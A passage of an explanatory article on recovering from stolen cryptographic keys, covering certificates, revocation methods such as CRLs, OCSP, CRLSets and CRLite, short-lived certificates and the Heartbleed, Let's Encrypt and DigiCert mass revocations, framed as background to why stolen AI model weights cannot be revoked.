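# Recovering from stolen cryptographic keys, and why stolen AI model weights cannot be revoked

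## What makes a stolen key dangerous, and what are model weights?

A cryptographic key is a long secret number that a computer uses to prove its identity or to read encrypted data. Websites, banks, software companies and governments depend on these keys. A key is a small file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Engineers have long recovered from such thefts by replacing the key and having everyone stop accepting the old one. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are also secret files that a thief can copy, and developers of the most capable models have strong reasons to guard them. But recovery from a stolen key relies on particular features of how people use keys.

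### Key pairs, certificates and chains of trust

Many cryptographic keys come in pairs. A program generates two mathematically related numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Knowing the public key does not let anyone work out the private one. To sign a message, the owner feeds the message and the private key into an algorithm, which outputs a short string called a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made for that message with the matching private key. Anyone can also use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. Signing and decrypting work the same way for whoever holds the private key, so a thief who has it can produce valid signatures and read messages encrypted for the owner.

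A public key doesn't identify its owner, so a browser that receives one from what looks like a bank needs some reason to believe that the bank holds the matching private key, which is kept secret. That reason is a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named site, person or company, with a start date and an end date. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signature browsers and operating systems accept, signs it. Certificates are public, and anyone can check the signature and dates independently, so they can safely be sent over untrusted networks and stored on untrusted servers, as Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008) note in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, the internet's certificate standard.

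To check the CA's signature, the browser needs the CA's public key. Browsers and operating systems come with a limited list of public keys belonging to "root" authorities, and chains of certificates cover the rest. In one chain published by Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, an intermediate authority called YR1 signs the website's certificate, Root YR signs YR1's certificate, and ISRG Root X1, which browsers already accept, signs Root YR's. (Let's Encrypt created Root YR in September 2025 and lists it as still awaiting inclusion by browser makers, so it needs the older root's signature.) The browser follows the chain until it reaches a key it already holds. Let's Encrypt keeps its root keys offline and issues site certificates from the intermediates, so a break-in at the machines that do the daily signing need not expose a root key.

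The relying party is whoever does the checking. Microsoft defines it as the person or computer that uses information from a certificate to make a security decision, typically while guarding a resource. Examples include a browser deciding whether to load a page and a phone deciding whether to install an update. The term also fits a login server that checks a password or code without a certificate. A key that proves identity has no effect until a relying party accepts it.

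### Three kinds of secret

*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists 27 types of key. For recovery from theft, most of them fall into three groups.

Keys that prove identity include a web server's private key, the key a software company uses to sign its updates, and a CA's signing key. A thief who copies one can impersonate its owner. The harm depends on whose key it is. A thief with a shop's key can impersonate the shop, but a thief with a CA's key can create fraudulent certificates for other people's names and, as Barker and Barker point out, fraudulent lists of revoked certificates.

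A thief can use a stolen decryption key, by contrast, without anyone else accepting it. The thief needs only the key and a copy of the encrypted data. Under Barker and Barker's rule, once such a key leaks, the owner has to assume that unauthorised people can read everything encrypted under it, past or future. A new key protects only what the owner later encrypts with it.

With a shared secret, both sides hold the same value, or something computed from it, and there is no public half. Passwords are one example. Another is the seed inside a login token, a small device that displays a new code every minute or so. The token computes the code from the seed and the time, the login server does the same calculation, and the user gets in if the two match. Anyone else with the seed can compute the code too. A shared secret can be stolen from either side, and the server may hold secrets for thousands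 of users. But the server is also the relying party, so a single organisation can stop a stolen secret from being used.

An owner can use one key pair for both signing and decrypting. Barker and Barker advise against this, partly because a single theft then does more damage and partly because the two uses require different handling. The owner may need to keep a decryption key for years to read old files, but should destroy a signing key as soon as its period of use ends.

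### A stolen web server key, step by step

Suppose a thief breaks into an online shop's web server and copies the file that holds its private key. The site keeps working and nobody notices.

When a customer visits the real shop, the server sends its certificate chain. The browser checks the signatures, the dates and the name. The server then signs some fresh data from that connection with its private key, and the browser verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate. After that, the two sides encrypt everything with a temporary key they have just agreed on. Anyone can copy the certificate, since it is public, but the signing step requires the private key, which the thief now has and can use to impersonate the shop.

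The thief still has to get between customers and the shop, for example by running a Wi-Fi network in a café or by tampering with the system that turns site names into network addresses. These customers see the right address and no warning. The thief can read their passwords and card numbers, alter the pages, and relay the traffic to the real shop so that their orders arrive as usual. But the thief cannot use the key to impersonate a bank, because the shop's certificate covers only the shop's own site names and does not authorise its holder to issue certificates.

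The thief may also be able to read traffic recorded before the break-in, depending on how the server was set up. In an older arrangement, the browser chose a secret and sent it to the server encrypted with the server's public key. A thief who recorded those connections can now decrypt them all. Under the current version of TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, both sides generate throwaway keys for each connection and the server uses its long-term key only to sign, so the stolen key can't decrypt old recordings.

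When the shop discovers the theft, it generates a new key pair, gets a certificate for the new public key, installs both, and asks the CA to revoke the old certificate. The thief's copy of the old private key still produces signatures that verify against the old public key. But once a customer's browser refuses the old certificate, it no longer accepts that public key as the shop's, so the thief can't impersonate the shop in that browser, which was the stolen key's only use against that customer.

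After the revocation, the thief still has the passwords and card numbers already collected, along with any recordings that the key can open. Programs that never receive notice of the revocation still accept the old certificate. If the shop used the same key on another system, that system needs its own repair.

### Revocation, rotation, expiry and distrust

The shop relied on two measures, revocation and rotation. There are two more, and they differ mainly in who has to do something.

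| Measure | What it means | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The certificate passes the end date written in it | Nobody, provided that relying parties check the date |
| Revocation | Relying parties stop accepting a key or certificate before it expires | The owner or someone else reports the problem, the CA revokes the certificate, and each relying party learns of it and refuses |
| Rotation | A new key takes the place of the old one, which the owner retires | The owner, and for a shared secret the other holder too |
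| Distrust | A CA disappears from the list that browsers or operating systems accept | The makers of browsers and operating systems, whose users then need the update |

Expiry is the slowest of these, but it can work against a theft that nobody has noticed, which Barker and Barker call the worst form of key compromise. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, sets the rules for website certificates. Since March 2026 these rules have capped a certificate's life at 200 days, a limit the Forum kept in the revision that took effect in August (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). Under the schedule in the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the cap falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Expiry doesn't help if the owner renews the certificate with the same key pair, because the thief's copy still matches the new certificate. Root certificates last far longer.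 The Root YR certificate, for example, is valid for twenty years, according to Gable (2025) in *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates*.

Revocation is faster in theory. A CA that obtains evidence of a stolen key must revoke the site's certificate within 24 hours, unless the certificate is short-lived (now seven days or less), in which case revocation is optional. The CA then has up to another 24 hours to publish an updated list of revoked certificates. Under the same rules, relying parties should check the list but are not required to, so informing browsers of the revocation is a separate problem.

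Rotating a key without revoking its old certificate leaves that certificate acceptable until it expires. With a shared secret, the server can delete the old value, and the thief's copy immediately stops working there. How difficult and expensive rotation is depends mostly on how many parties rely on the key. Barker and Barker describe recovery as relatively simple and inexpensive when a key protects one organisation's data or the traffic between two parties, and as complex and expensive when many parties share it. Replacing a root authority's private key is the extreme case, because everyone who uses the system must obtain and install a new root certificate.

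Distrust exists because a root signs its own certificate, so no higher authority can revoke it. A thief with the root's key could also sign false revocation lists. The companies that maintain the lists of trusted roots therefore decide whether to keep trusting a root, and Let's Encrypt warns that they may stop before its certificate expires.

All four measures change what relying parties accept. None of them reaches the thief's copy.

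### Model weights

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are roughly random. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, treats the weights as the part of an AI system most worth protecting, because they are the product of the data, computing power and research that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, and an estimate that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes of storage.

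To run a model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of its processors, usually many of them. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about four tokens for every three words), and turns each token into a list of numbers. The computer passes those numbers through a long series of layers, using the weights to multiply and add them. The output is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the token after that, without changing the weights.

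Weights do nothing by themselves, but according to RAND, someone who has them needs only two more things to run the model. The first is the architecture, the plan of layers and operations that the weights fit into. It is much less information than the weights and harder to keep secret, and a thief might infer it from how the weights are arranged. The second is computing power, and running a model costs very little compared with training it. RAND estimated the cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, GPT-4's reported training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens.

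Most people use AI models without ever holding the weights. They type into an app, or their software exchanges text with the developer's servers through an interface called an API. The weights stay on those servers, so the developer controls every request and can keep records, block some uses, close an account or retire the model. Software that uses an API normally identifies itself with an access key, a shared secret much like a password. If a thief steals a customer's access key, the developer can cancel it and lock the thief out, because the developer's server is the relying party.

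Someone with a copy of the weights can run the same calculation on other machines without sending the developer a request. Many people do this lawfully with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Copies have also spread against developers' wishes. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

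The shop in the example recovered because the thief could use the key only if customers' browsers accepted it, and the browsers could stop accepting it. Does using a stolen copy of a model's weights also depend on someone who can later refuse, and if not, could a developer make it so?

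## How does a browser learn that a certificate has been revoked?

Revoking the shop's old certificate protects a customer only if the customer's browser receives notice of the revocation. The certificate itself can't show that it has been revoked, because the thief's copy has the same signature, name and dates as on the day the CA issued it. Every browser that might visit the shop has to get the information another way, preferably before the thief's next victim connects. Engineers have built five methods of delivering it, and for a long time none of them worked well.

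### Lists and queries

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a file that a CA signs and publishes regularly. It contains the serial number of each unexpired certificate the CA has revoked, the time of revocation and sometimes a reason. A browser that uses CRLs reads the list's address from the certificate, downloads the list, checks its signature and dates, and searches it for the certificate's serial number.

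Each list gives a date for the next one, and a browser may keep using its copy until then. Geoff Huston examined a Let's Encrypt list in *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. The list was issued on 22 April 2026, and the next was due on 1 May. A browser that downloaded the list on 22 April could miss new revocations for nine days.

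Size is a bigger problem, because the browser has to download every entry on a list to look up one certificate. Huston's example was small, with 1,562 entries. According to *A New Life for Certificate Revocation Lists* (Gable, 2022), Let's Encrypt had more than 200 million active certificates in 2022, and one list revoking them all would have exceeded 8 gigabytes. Let's Encrypt therefore split its lists into 128 parts. Most browsers had long since stopped downloading CRLs when loading a page, because it took too long.

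The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check a single certificate. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to a server run by the CA, which returns a short signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This shifts much of the work to the CA, whose server has to respond quickly at all hours. The answer can also be out of date, because it usually comes from the CA's latest revocation list and browsers may reuse it for about a week. A browser that received "good" on Monday may still accept the certificate on Friday, even if the CA revoked it on Tuesday.

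OCSP also reduces privacy, because the CA can see from each query which site someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Queries usually travel unencrypted, so others along the route can read them too.

### Why soft-fail helps the attacker

If no answer comes, the browser can either reject the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail). Browser makers mostly chose soft-fail, for reasons the Google engineer Adam Langley gave in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. Hotel Wi-Fi often has a login page that uses https but blocks all other traffic, including OCSP queries, until the guest has logged in. Under hard-fail, the guest could never load that page. A CA outage under hard-fail would also take down every site that used the CA's certificates, which would make its servers an attractive target.

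Most queries do get an answer, but soft-fail doesn't protect customers when the thief controls their network. A thief with the shop's key could run the Wi-Fi in a café and send a customer's browser the revoked certificate. The browser then queries the CA over the café's Wi-Fi, and the thief's equipment drops the query. The thief can't forge a "good" answer, because the CA signs those, but under soft-fail the browser eventually stops waiting and loads the page without one.

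Langley tested this in ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011) with a small program that passed https connections through but returned an error to every revocation check. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari showed no sign of the error. Firefox 3.6 removed the marking it gave to sites whose owners had been vetted more thoroughly, but Langley didn't notice until a reader pointed it out. Chrome 12 displayed a small warning that Langley expected most people to ignore. Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012).

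Some attackers are close to the shop's server rather than to its customers, or have redirected the shop's name to other machines. They usually can't block revocation queries from customers around the world. In 2011 Langley thought revocation would work against an attacker close to the server, but by 2014 was arguing that online checks were useless here too, because an attacker who controls the site's traffic can pass a CA's test for control of the site and get new certificates in the shop's name, so revoking the stolen one achieves little.

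Langley made an exception for signed software. Someone who emails a malicious program to a stranger normally has no control over the stranger's network, so even a soft-fail check will often catch a revoked signing certificate.

### Stapled answers

With stapling, the shop's server periodically fetches the CA's signed answer about its certificate, so the customer's browser doesn't have to. The server attaches ("staples") the answer to the certificate when a customer connects. This removes the delay for the customer and keeps the CA from learning who is visiting, but the answer can still be several days old.

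Ordinary stapling doesn't stop the thief, who runs the server the victim has reached and can leave the answer out. The browser then either sends its own query, which the thief blocks, or doesn't check at all. A later addition called Must-Staple was meant to fix this with a marker in the certificate that tells browsers to require a current stapled answer. The thief could still attach the last "good" answer from before the revocation, but only until it expired a few days later.

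Must-Staple could have worked against the thief in the café, but site owners had to opt in, and very few did. Let's Encrypt found that only a very small percentage of its subscribers requested it, and stopped accepting those requests in May 2025.

### What a 2015 study measured

Site owners, CAs and browsers all have to do their part for revocation to work. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) measured all three in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. They used 74 roughly weekly scans, run between October 2013 and March 2015, in which the security company Rapid7 tried every IPv4 address and collected the certificates that servers presented. After discarding invalid ones, such as those that home routers sign for themselves, they had about 5.1 million site certificates. They also downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day for six months to find out which of these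 certificates the CAs had revoked.

"An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI" is best known for finding that 8% of "fresh" certificates, meaning those within their validity dates, had been revoked. That figure includes certificates that no server was still using. The abstract describes it as 8% of "the certificates served", which could be misread to mean that one working site in twelve was using a revoked certificate. CAs had revoked less than 1% of the certificates that servers were still presenting. Most of the revocations followed Heartbleed, a software bug that had put keys on many servers at risk in April 2014. Before that, a little over 1% of fresh certificates were revoked.

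The 8% is probably still the more useful number for someone worried about stolen keys, because a thief can keep presenting a certificate after its owner has replaced it.

To find out what browsers checked, Liu and colleagues created their own root certificate, installed it on test machines and built 244 test cases. These varied the length of the chain, which certificate was revoked, whether the browser had to use a CRL or OCSP, and whether the revocation server could be reached. They ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. In its default settings, no browser both checked every certificate in the chain and refused to proceed whenever revocation information was missing.

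Internet Explorer came closest to checking revocation fully. Version 11 rejected a site's certificate if it couldn't get the certificate's revocation status, and version 10 asked the user what to do. Firefox ignored CRLs and, for ordinary sites, sent an OCSP query about the site's own certificate but not about the intermediate authorities above it. Chrome made most of its online checks only for "extended validation" certificates, whose owners are vetted more thoroughly. None of the mobile browsers checked for revocation. Those on Android requested a stapled answer but ignored it, even when it was "revoked".

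### Lists that the browser maker delivers

Chrome already had another method by the time of these tests. In 2012 Langley announced that Google would drop most online checks and deliver revocations through Chrome's update system. Google's computers collect the CAs' lists, select some of the entries and send them to every copy of Chrome as a CRLSet. Chrome then looks up certificates in the CRLSet stored on the user's device.

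With this design, the browser makes no query that an attacker could block at the moment of the attack. An attacker can still block the updates, but has to do so continuously from the time of the revocation. Someone who controls a customer's connection only while the customer is in a café can't do that, though a government that controls a country's cables might.

CRLSets contain too few of the revocations that CAs issue. Liu and colleagues found only 41,105 of 11.5 million revocations in them, or 0.35%. Even for the thousand most popular sites, only 41 of 392 revoked certificates ever appeared. The revocations that were included usually appeared within a day or two. Google had capped the file at 250 kilobytes and hoped that CAs would label the revocations that mattered for security so that it could leave out the routine ones, but CAs mostly didn't.

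Chrome's CRLSets still seem to cover very few revocations. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) puts the figure at about 35,000 of four million, a little under 1%. Huston used a public tool to read CRLSets in April 2026 and counted only 1,081 entries. The two counts are hard to reconcile, and Google doesn't publish how it chooses which revocations to include. The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets* says the lists are mainly for blocking certificates quickly in emergencies and only secondarily for other revocations. It also confirms that Chrome doesn't generally check revocation online. An ordinary shop that loses its key should therefore assume that most Chrome users will keep accepting the old certificate until it expires. Huston estimates that Chrome has 80% of the browser market.

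Firefox now uses CRLite, which also arrives with the browser's updates but is meant to include every revocation. Mozilla gathers about 3,000 active CRLs, 300 megabytes in all, and compares them with public logs of the certificates that CAs have issued. It then compresses the result into a filter, a structure that can test whether an item belongs to a set without storing the set. A simple filter never misses a revoked certificate but wrongly flags some good ones. Mozilla knows from the logs which good certificates exist, so it can find these mistakes in advance and add a second filter that corrects them. Firefox downloads about 300 kilobytes a day on average and updates its copy every 12 hours.

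Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137. It then planned to switch off OCSP in version 142 for the most common type of certificate, for which the CA checks only that the applicant controls the site's name. Mobile versions did not yet have CRLite when Mozilla described it in August 2025.

In April 2026, Huston obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoked it a few hours later, confirmed that it was on the CA's list, and opened the site 48 hours after the revocation. Chrome, Safari and Firefox 148 all loaded it. Huston blames browsers for storing only some revocations, which fits Chrome but not Mozilla's description of CRLite. The 48-hour wait left little margin, because a CA may take up to 24 hours to publish a revocation and Firefox may take up to 12 more to fetch an update, plus the time Mozilla needs to build it. The test also covered only one, newly issued certificate.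 Firefox probably should still have caught the revocation, and the test is worth repeating with older certificates and a longer wait.

### The end of OCSP

CAs are phasing out OCSP, which browser makers no longer require them to offer. Let's Encrypt turned its service off on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that the service handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak earlier that year, and gives privacy as the main reason for ending it. Let's Encrypt didn't keep records of who visited which sites, but it might have kept some by accident, or a court might have forced it to. Google's CA postponed its cut-off to 1 May 2026 because some users needed more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

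I would have expected this change to cost little security on the web, given how easily attackers could defeat the queries.

 

The loss affects mail servers, company software and other non-browser programs more than it affects browsers, because these programs don't receive a CRLSet or CRLite. Gable noted in 2022 that they still lacked a reliable way to check revocation.

### Certificates that expire within days

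Langley's preferred solution in 2011 was to replace revocation with certificates that lasted only a few days. The server could download each new certificate automatically, and an owner who wanted to "revoke" one would just stop renewing it. The owner could keep the same key pair from one certificate to the next unless the private key was stolen.

Expiry avoids the soft-fail problem because the browser needs no message from anyone. The CA signs the end date as part of the certificate, so the thief in the café can't change it or gain anything by blocking traffic. A CA outage also matters much less. Six hours of downtime would have taken sites offline under hard-fail OCSP, but with certificates that last several days, servers can retry a failed renewal later.

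The industry took a step in this direction in April 2025, when the members of the CA/Browser Forum voted for the gradual cut described earlier, from a maximum certificate lifetime of 398 days to 47. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and 25 CAs voted in favour, and five CAs abstained. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) justifies the change partly by the failures of revocation, arguing that CRLs and OCSP need several parties to act, while browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. The ballot also cuts how long a CA can rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the site, from 398 days to 10.

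Let's Encrypt will get there sooner. The lifetime of its default certificates will fall from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and to 45 in February 2028, according to *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

Certificates that last only days also exist already. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) says that Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates last 160 hours. Let's Encrypt announced them in January 2025 and opened them to everyone on 15 January 2026. Huston seems to have overlooked them three months later, when he quoted Langley's proposal and answered "Not to my knowledge" to whether anyone had acted on it in the 15 years since. Google's CA issues short-lived certificates too, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*.

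Huston describes common practice more accurately. The six-day certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because many site owners haven't fully automated renewal. In July 2026 the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

Huston also objects that even the new limits are far too long. Attackers now do their damage in minutes, so cutting a certificate's life from 90 days to 45 makes little difference, and cutting it to seven probably doesn't either. Huston calls the arrangement "same-week service in a nanosecond world" and would rather publish sites' public keys in the domain name system, the directory that turns site names into network addresses. Copies of its records typically expire within hours or days, and computers then have to fetch them again.

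A six-day certificate won't stop a thief who needs the key only briefly, such as one who collects a thousand passwords in the first ten minutes. Instant revocation wouldn't either, because somebody has to discover the theft before anyone can revoke the certificate.

The thief can also keep using a stolen key after the first ten minutes, at a different café each week. If the shop replaces its key but its customers' browsers never receive notice of the revocation, a thief who copied the key on the first day of a 90-day certificate can use it for three months. With a 160-hour certificate, the thief has less than a week, which is shorter than the nine days that a browser could rely on the revocation list Huston examined.

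## What happens when thousands of certificates must be replaced at once?

A shop that discovers its key was stolen has to replace one or a few certificates. But on 7 April 2014, the operators of hundreds of thousands of websites learned that anyone could have copied their keys at any time in the previous two years. The cause was Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code that many web servers use.

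The bug was in a minor feature called the heartbeat. Either end of a connection can send a short message, which the other sends back to show that it is still there. The sender also states how long the message is, and the faulty versions of OpenSSL didn't check that number. An attacker could send a single byte, give its length as 65,535 bytes, and get back that byte plus about 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in the server's memory. The attacker couldn't choose which part of the memory to read, but could repeat the request as often as necessary. OpenSSL kept no log of heartbeats, so a site's owner couldn't tell afterwards whether anyone had done this.

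At first it wasn't clear whether an attacker could get a private key this way. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites, attacked its own test server and found no trace of the key. It then put a server online and invited the public to try, and someone published the key nine hours later. Cloudflare's *The Heartbleed Aftermath* (2014) estimates that a dedicated attacker would need about two hours.

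It is less certain whether anyone had done so before the bug was announced in April 2014. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that between 24% and 55% of the https sites among the million most popular websites had been vulnerable. They searched old traffic recordings from four networks and found no attacks from before the announcement. Attempts began less than 24 hours after it and came from almost 700 sources. If a site installed the corrected software on the first day, its key had therefore probably not been stolen, but four networks are a small sample, and the site's owner had no way to check.

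### Patch, reissue, revoke

Each owner had to patch OpenSSL and, as the shop did, get a certificate for a new key pair and have the old certificate revoked. Patching stopped further leaks but did nothing about a key that someone had already copied. It was better to patch before replacing the key, because an unpatched server could leak the new key in the same way.

Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), measured how many owners did all this. They analyzed 28 of the Rapid7 scans that Liu and colleagues later used, and kept only the valid certificates from sites on a list of the million most popular. This left 628,692 certificates from 166,124 domains.

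Zhang and colleagues also needed to know which servers had been vulnerable before they were patched. A patched server no longer leaks memory, but it usually still offers the heartbeat feature. Almost no web server software offered that feature except the OpenSSL versions with the bug and the new version that fixed it, so the researchers could still recognise most of the previously vulnerable servers three weeks later. They checked the method on 8,651 servers that another team had found vulnerable on 9 April, and it identified 98% of them. The method would wrongly include a site that had moved straight from a much older OpenSSL to the corrected version, but they thought such moves were rare.

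Researchers counted 107,712 certificates whose keys Heartbleed could have exposed. By 30 April, owners had reissued 26.7% of these certificates and revoked fewer than 13%. Most owners had patched their software, though, and only about a tenth of the certificates on affected servers were on machines that still had the bug.

Even site owners who replaced their certificates often didn't have the old ones revoked. Zhang and colleagues identified 36,781 reissues that were probably a response to Heartbleed, because the old certificate had more than 60 days left and the site didn't often replace its certificates. In 60% of these cases, the owner never had the old certificate revoked. These owners had done the laborious work of generating a key and installing a new certificate, but a thief with the old key could still impersonate them. A fifth of the unrevoked certificates had at least two years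 left, and a few would have lasted until 2020. Under the current 200-day limit on new certificates, a thief could exploit the same failure for months at most.

The timing of the revocations suggests that people were the bottleneck. The number of sites revoking certificates each day rose as much as 40-fold after the announcement, but fell on each of the next three weekends. Slow publishing by CAs doesn't explain the dips, since 95% of their revocation lists were less than a day old when the researchers downloaded them. Either site administrators or CA staff were taking weekends off, but the data don't show which. By 28 April the daily number was close to its level before the announcement, so most owners who were going to revoke had probably done so.

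To learn why so few finished, Zhang and colleagues asked some administrators and got seven replies, which is enough for anecdotes only. Some thought their servers weren't sensitive enough to justify the effort. Others believed they were safe because they had patched quickly, although the bug had been in OpenSSL for two years by then. Some wanted to replace certificates but met resistance from colleagues who found the process too complicated.

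More popular sites did somewhat better. Owners of extended validation certificates were barely more careful than the rest. They hadn't reissued 67% of their exposed certificates after two weeks, and hadn't revoked about 87% after three weeks.

Some owners may not have known they had a problem. Durumeric and colleagues contacted the operators of servers that were still vulnerable three weeks after the announcement, in two waves so they could compare operators who had been notified with those who hadn't yet. Notification increased patching by 47%. They didn't test whether a similar message would get people to replace their certificates, which takes more work. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after the first 48 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month.

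### New certificates for old keys

Some owners got a new certificate but kept the same key pair, which gave them no protection because a stolen copy of the key works with the new certificate too. Zhang and colleagues found this in 4.1% of the reissues after Heartbleed. Among the slower sites that Durumeric and colleagues followed, the share was 14%.

Administrators can easily reuse the old key by mistake when they replace a certificate. They request a certificate by sending the CA a file that contains the public key, and many keep the file and send it again next time. Before Heartbleed, up to half of all reissued certificates had the same key as the ones they replaced, which is harmless as long as nobody has stolen the private key.

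The internet services company Netcraft counted more than 30,000 certificates that owners had replaced and revoked after Heartbleed without changing the key. It divided the affected sites as follows:

| What the owner had done | Share of affected sites |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% |
| New certificate with a new key, old certificate not revoked | 21% |
| New certificate with a new key, old certificate revoked | 14% |
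| New certificate with the same key, old certificate revoked | 5% |
| New certificate with the same key, old certificate not revoked | 2% |

Netcraft found a higher replacement rate than Zhang and colleagues did (about 42% against 27%), but the two teams looked at different sets of sites, and Netcraft counted sites rather than certificates. They roughly agree that at most about one in seven completed every step. Netcraft's 14% even includes some sites whose old certificates expired soon after the announcement.

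Netcraft considered the 5% group the most dangerous, because its members probably thought they had fixed everything. One member was Quebec's public car insurer, whose CA revoked the old certificate on 29 April, recorded "keyCompromise" as the reason, and still signed a new certificate for the same key. CAs could have prevented this by keeping a list of the public keys in revoked certificates and refusing requests that contained them, but most didn't seem to do this.

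The CA/Browser Forum's rules at the time could have justified a much stricter response. According to Netcraft, a key counted as compromised under the rules if an outsider had a practical way to discover it, even without evidence that anyone had. By that definition, Heartbleed had compromised the key of every vulnerable server.

### The bandwidth bill

Cloudflare did take all three steps for every certificate it managed. It had known about the bug since 31 March and patched its servers before the public announcement, but it did not finish the mass revocation until 16 April. Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) gives the expense as the reason it did not revoke everything at once.

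Most of Cloudflare's certificates came from a CA called GlobalSign. Netcraft's *Chrome users oblivious to Heartbleed revocation tsunami* (2014) reports that one of GlobalSign's revocation lists gained almost 134,000 entries and grew from about 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. Programs downloading the longer list added about 40 gigabits per second of traffic, or roughly a thousand complete downloads every second.

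Cloudflare assumed that bandwidth cost about $10 a month for each megabit per second. At that price, 40 gigabits per second (40,000 megabits per second) would cost $400,000 a month, or about $3 for each revoked certificate. Using Amazon's list prices for the same service, Cloudflare estimated the cost at $952,992 a month.

Nobody paid either amount, because Cloudflare already helped run GlobalSign's revocation servers and handled the extra traffic without charging more. The estimate also assumes that traffic stayed at its new level all month. Cloudflare had a commercial interest too, since the post ends by offering its help to other CAs. Even so, the load caused major disruption to Cloudflare's own systems, according to its *Heartbleed Revisited*, which attributes the downloads mostly to computers running Windows.

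All the CAs' revocation lists together already came to more than 100 megabytes. Netcraft's *Revoke the time is nigh* estimated that they would grow by about 35% if every owner followed Cloudflare's example and revoked the affected certificates.

This cost should be much lower now, because most browsers no longer download whole revocation lists and some CAs split them into small parts. The certificates must still be replaced, and two later incidents give a better idea of how much work that takes.

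### Let's Encrypt holds back

In 2020 and 2024, two CAs had to revoke large numbers of certificates because they had made mistakes in issuing them. No keys had been stolen, but the owners still had to get new certificates and install them on every affected machine before a deadline, which is most of what a theft would have required. Recovering from a theft would probably have taken more work, because the owners would also have needed new keys.

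A site's owner can publish a record in the domain name system listing the CAs that may issue certificates for the site, and CAs have to check it shortly before issuing. On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found that its software had sometimes skipped this check for certificates covering several site names. The bug affected 3,048,289 certificates, about a million of them duplicates, according to Let's Encrypt (2020). Nearly all were harmless, because the owners had wanted them and had never forbidden Let's Encrypt to issue them, but the rules still required Let's Encrypt to revoke all the affected certificates by 5 March.

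As the deadline approached, Let's Encrypt decided to leave more than a million certificates unrevoked because their owners hadn't replaced them. Its *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) says that revoking them could have broken a great many sites and worried their visitors. By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56% of those affected, including 445 for sites whose records forbade it to issue them. About two-thirds of the other 1,336,893 were definitely still in use.

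Let's Encrypt's incident report to Mozilla gives another reason for leaving certificates unrevoked. Visitors to a site with a revoked certificate would see an error and search for a way past it. For Firefox, the top Google result told them to turn off revocation checking. They would probably never turn it back on, so they would miss every later warning about a revoked certificate that was dangerous. Others would get used to clicking through errors. Let's Encrypt acknowledged that this reasoning would apply to any future revocation of millions of certificates. It would also apply after a mass theft of keys, although leaving the certificates unrevoked would then be far more dangerous.

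Let's Encrypt had first asked for an exemption. Mozilla replied that it didn't grant any and that a CA has to decide for itself whether the harm of revoking on time outweighs the risk of waiting. For the next twelve weeks, Let's Encrypt looked for newly replaced certificates about twice a week and revoked them. By 29 May, none of the affected certificates was still valid, but many had expired after 90 days without being revoked. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2021) found that Let's Encrypt revoked 773,000 of the affected certificates that expired in March 2020 and let another 297,000 expire without revoking them.

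### DigiCert is taken to court

DigiCert, one of the largest commercial CAs, made an even smaller mistake. To prove control of a site, a customer can add a random value from DigiCert to the site's domain name system entries. In one version, the value must begin with an underscore so that it can't coincide with a real site name. For about five years, DigiCert's software didn't always add the underscore or check for it. The random value was so long that an accidental match was practically impossible, as DigiCert (2024) points out. The rules still required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours, the same deadline as for a stolen key.

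The error affected 83,267 website certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to the German technology news site heise (2024). DigiCert notified them on the evening of 29 July 2024 and at first refused all requests for more time. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) that the revocations might disrupt websites and other services.

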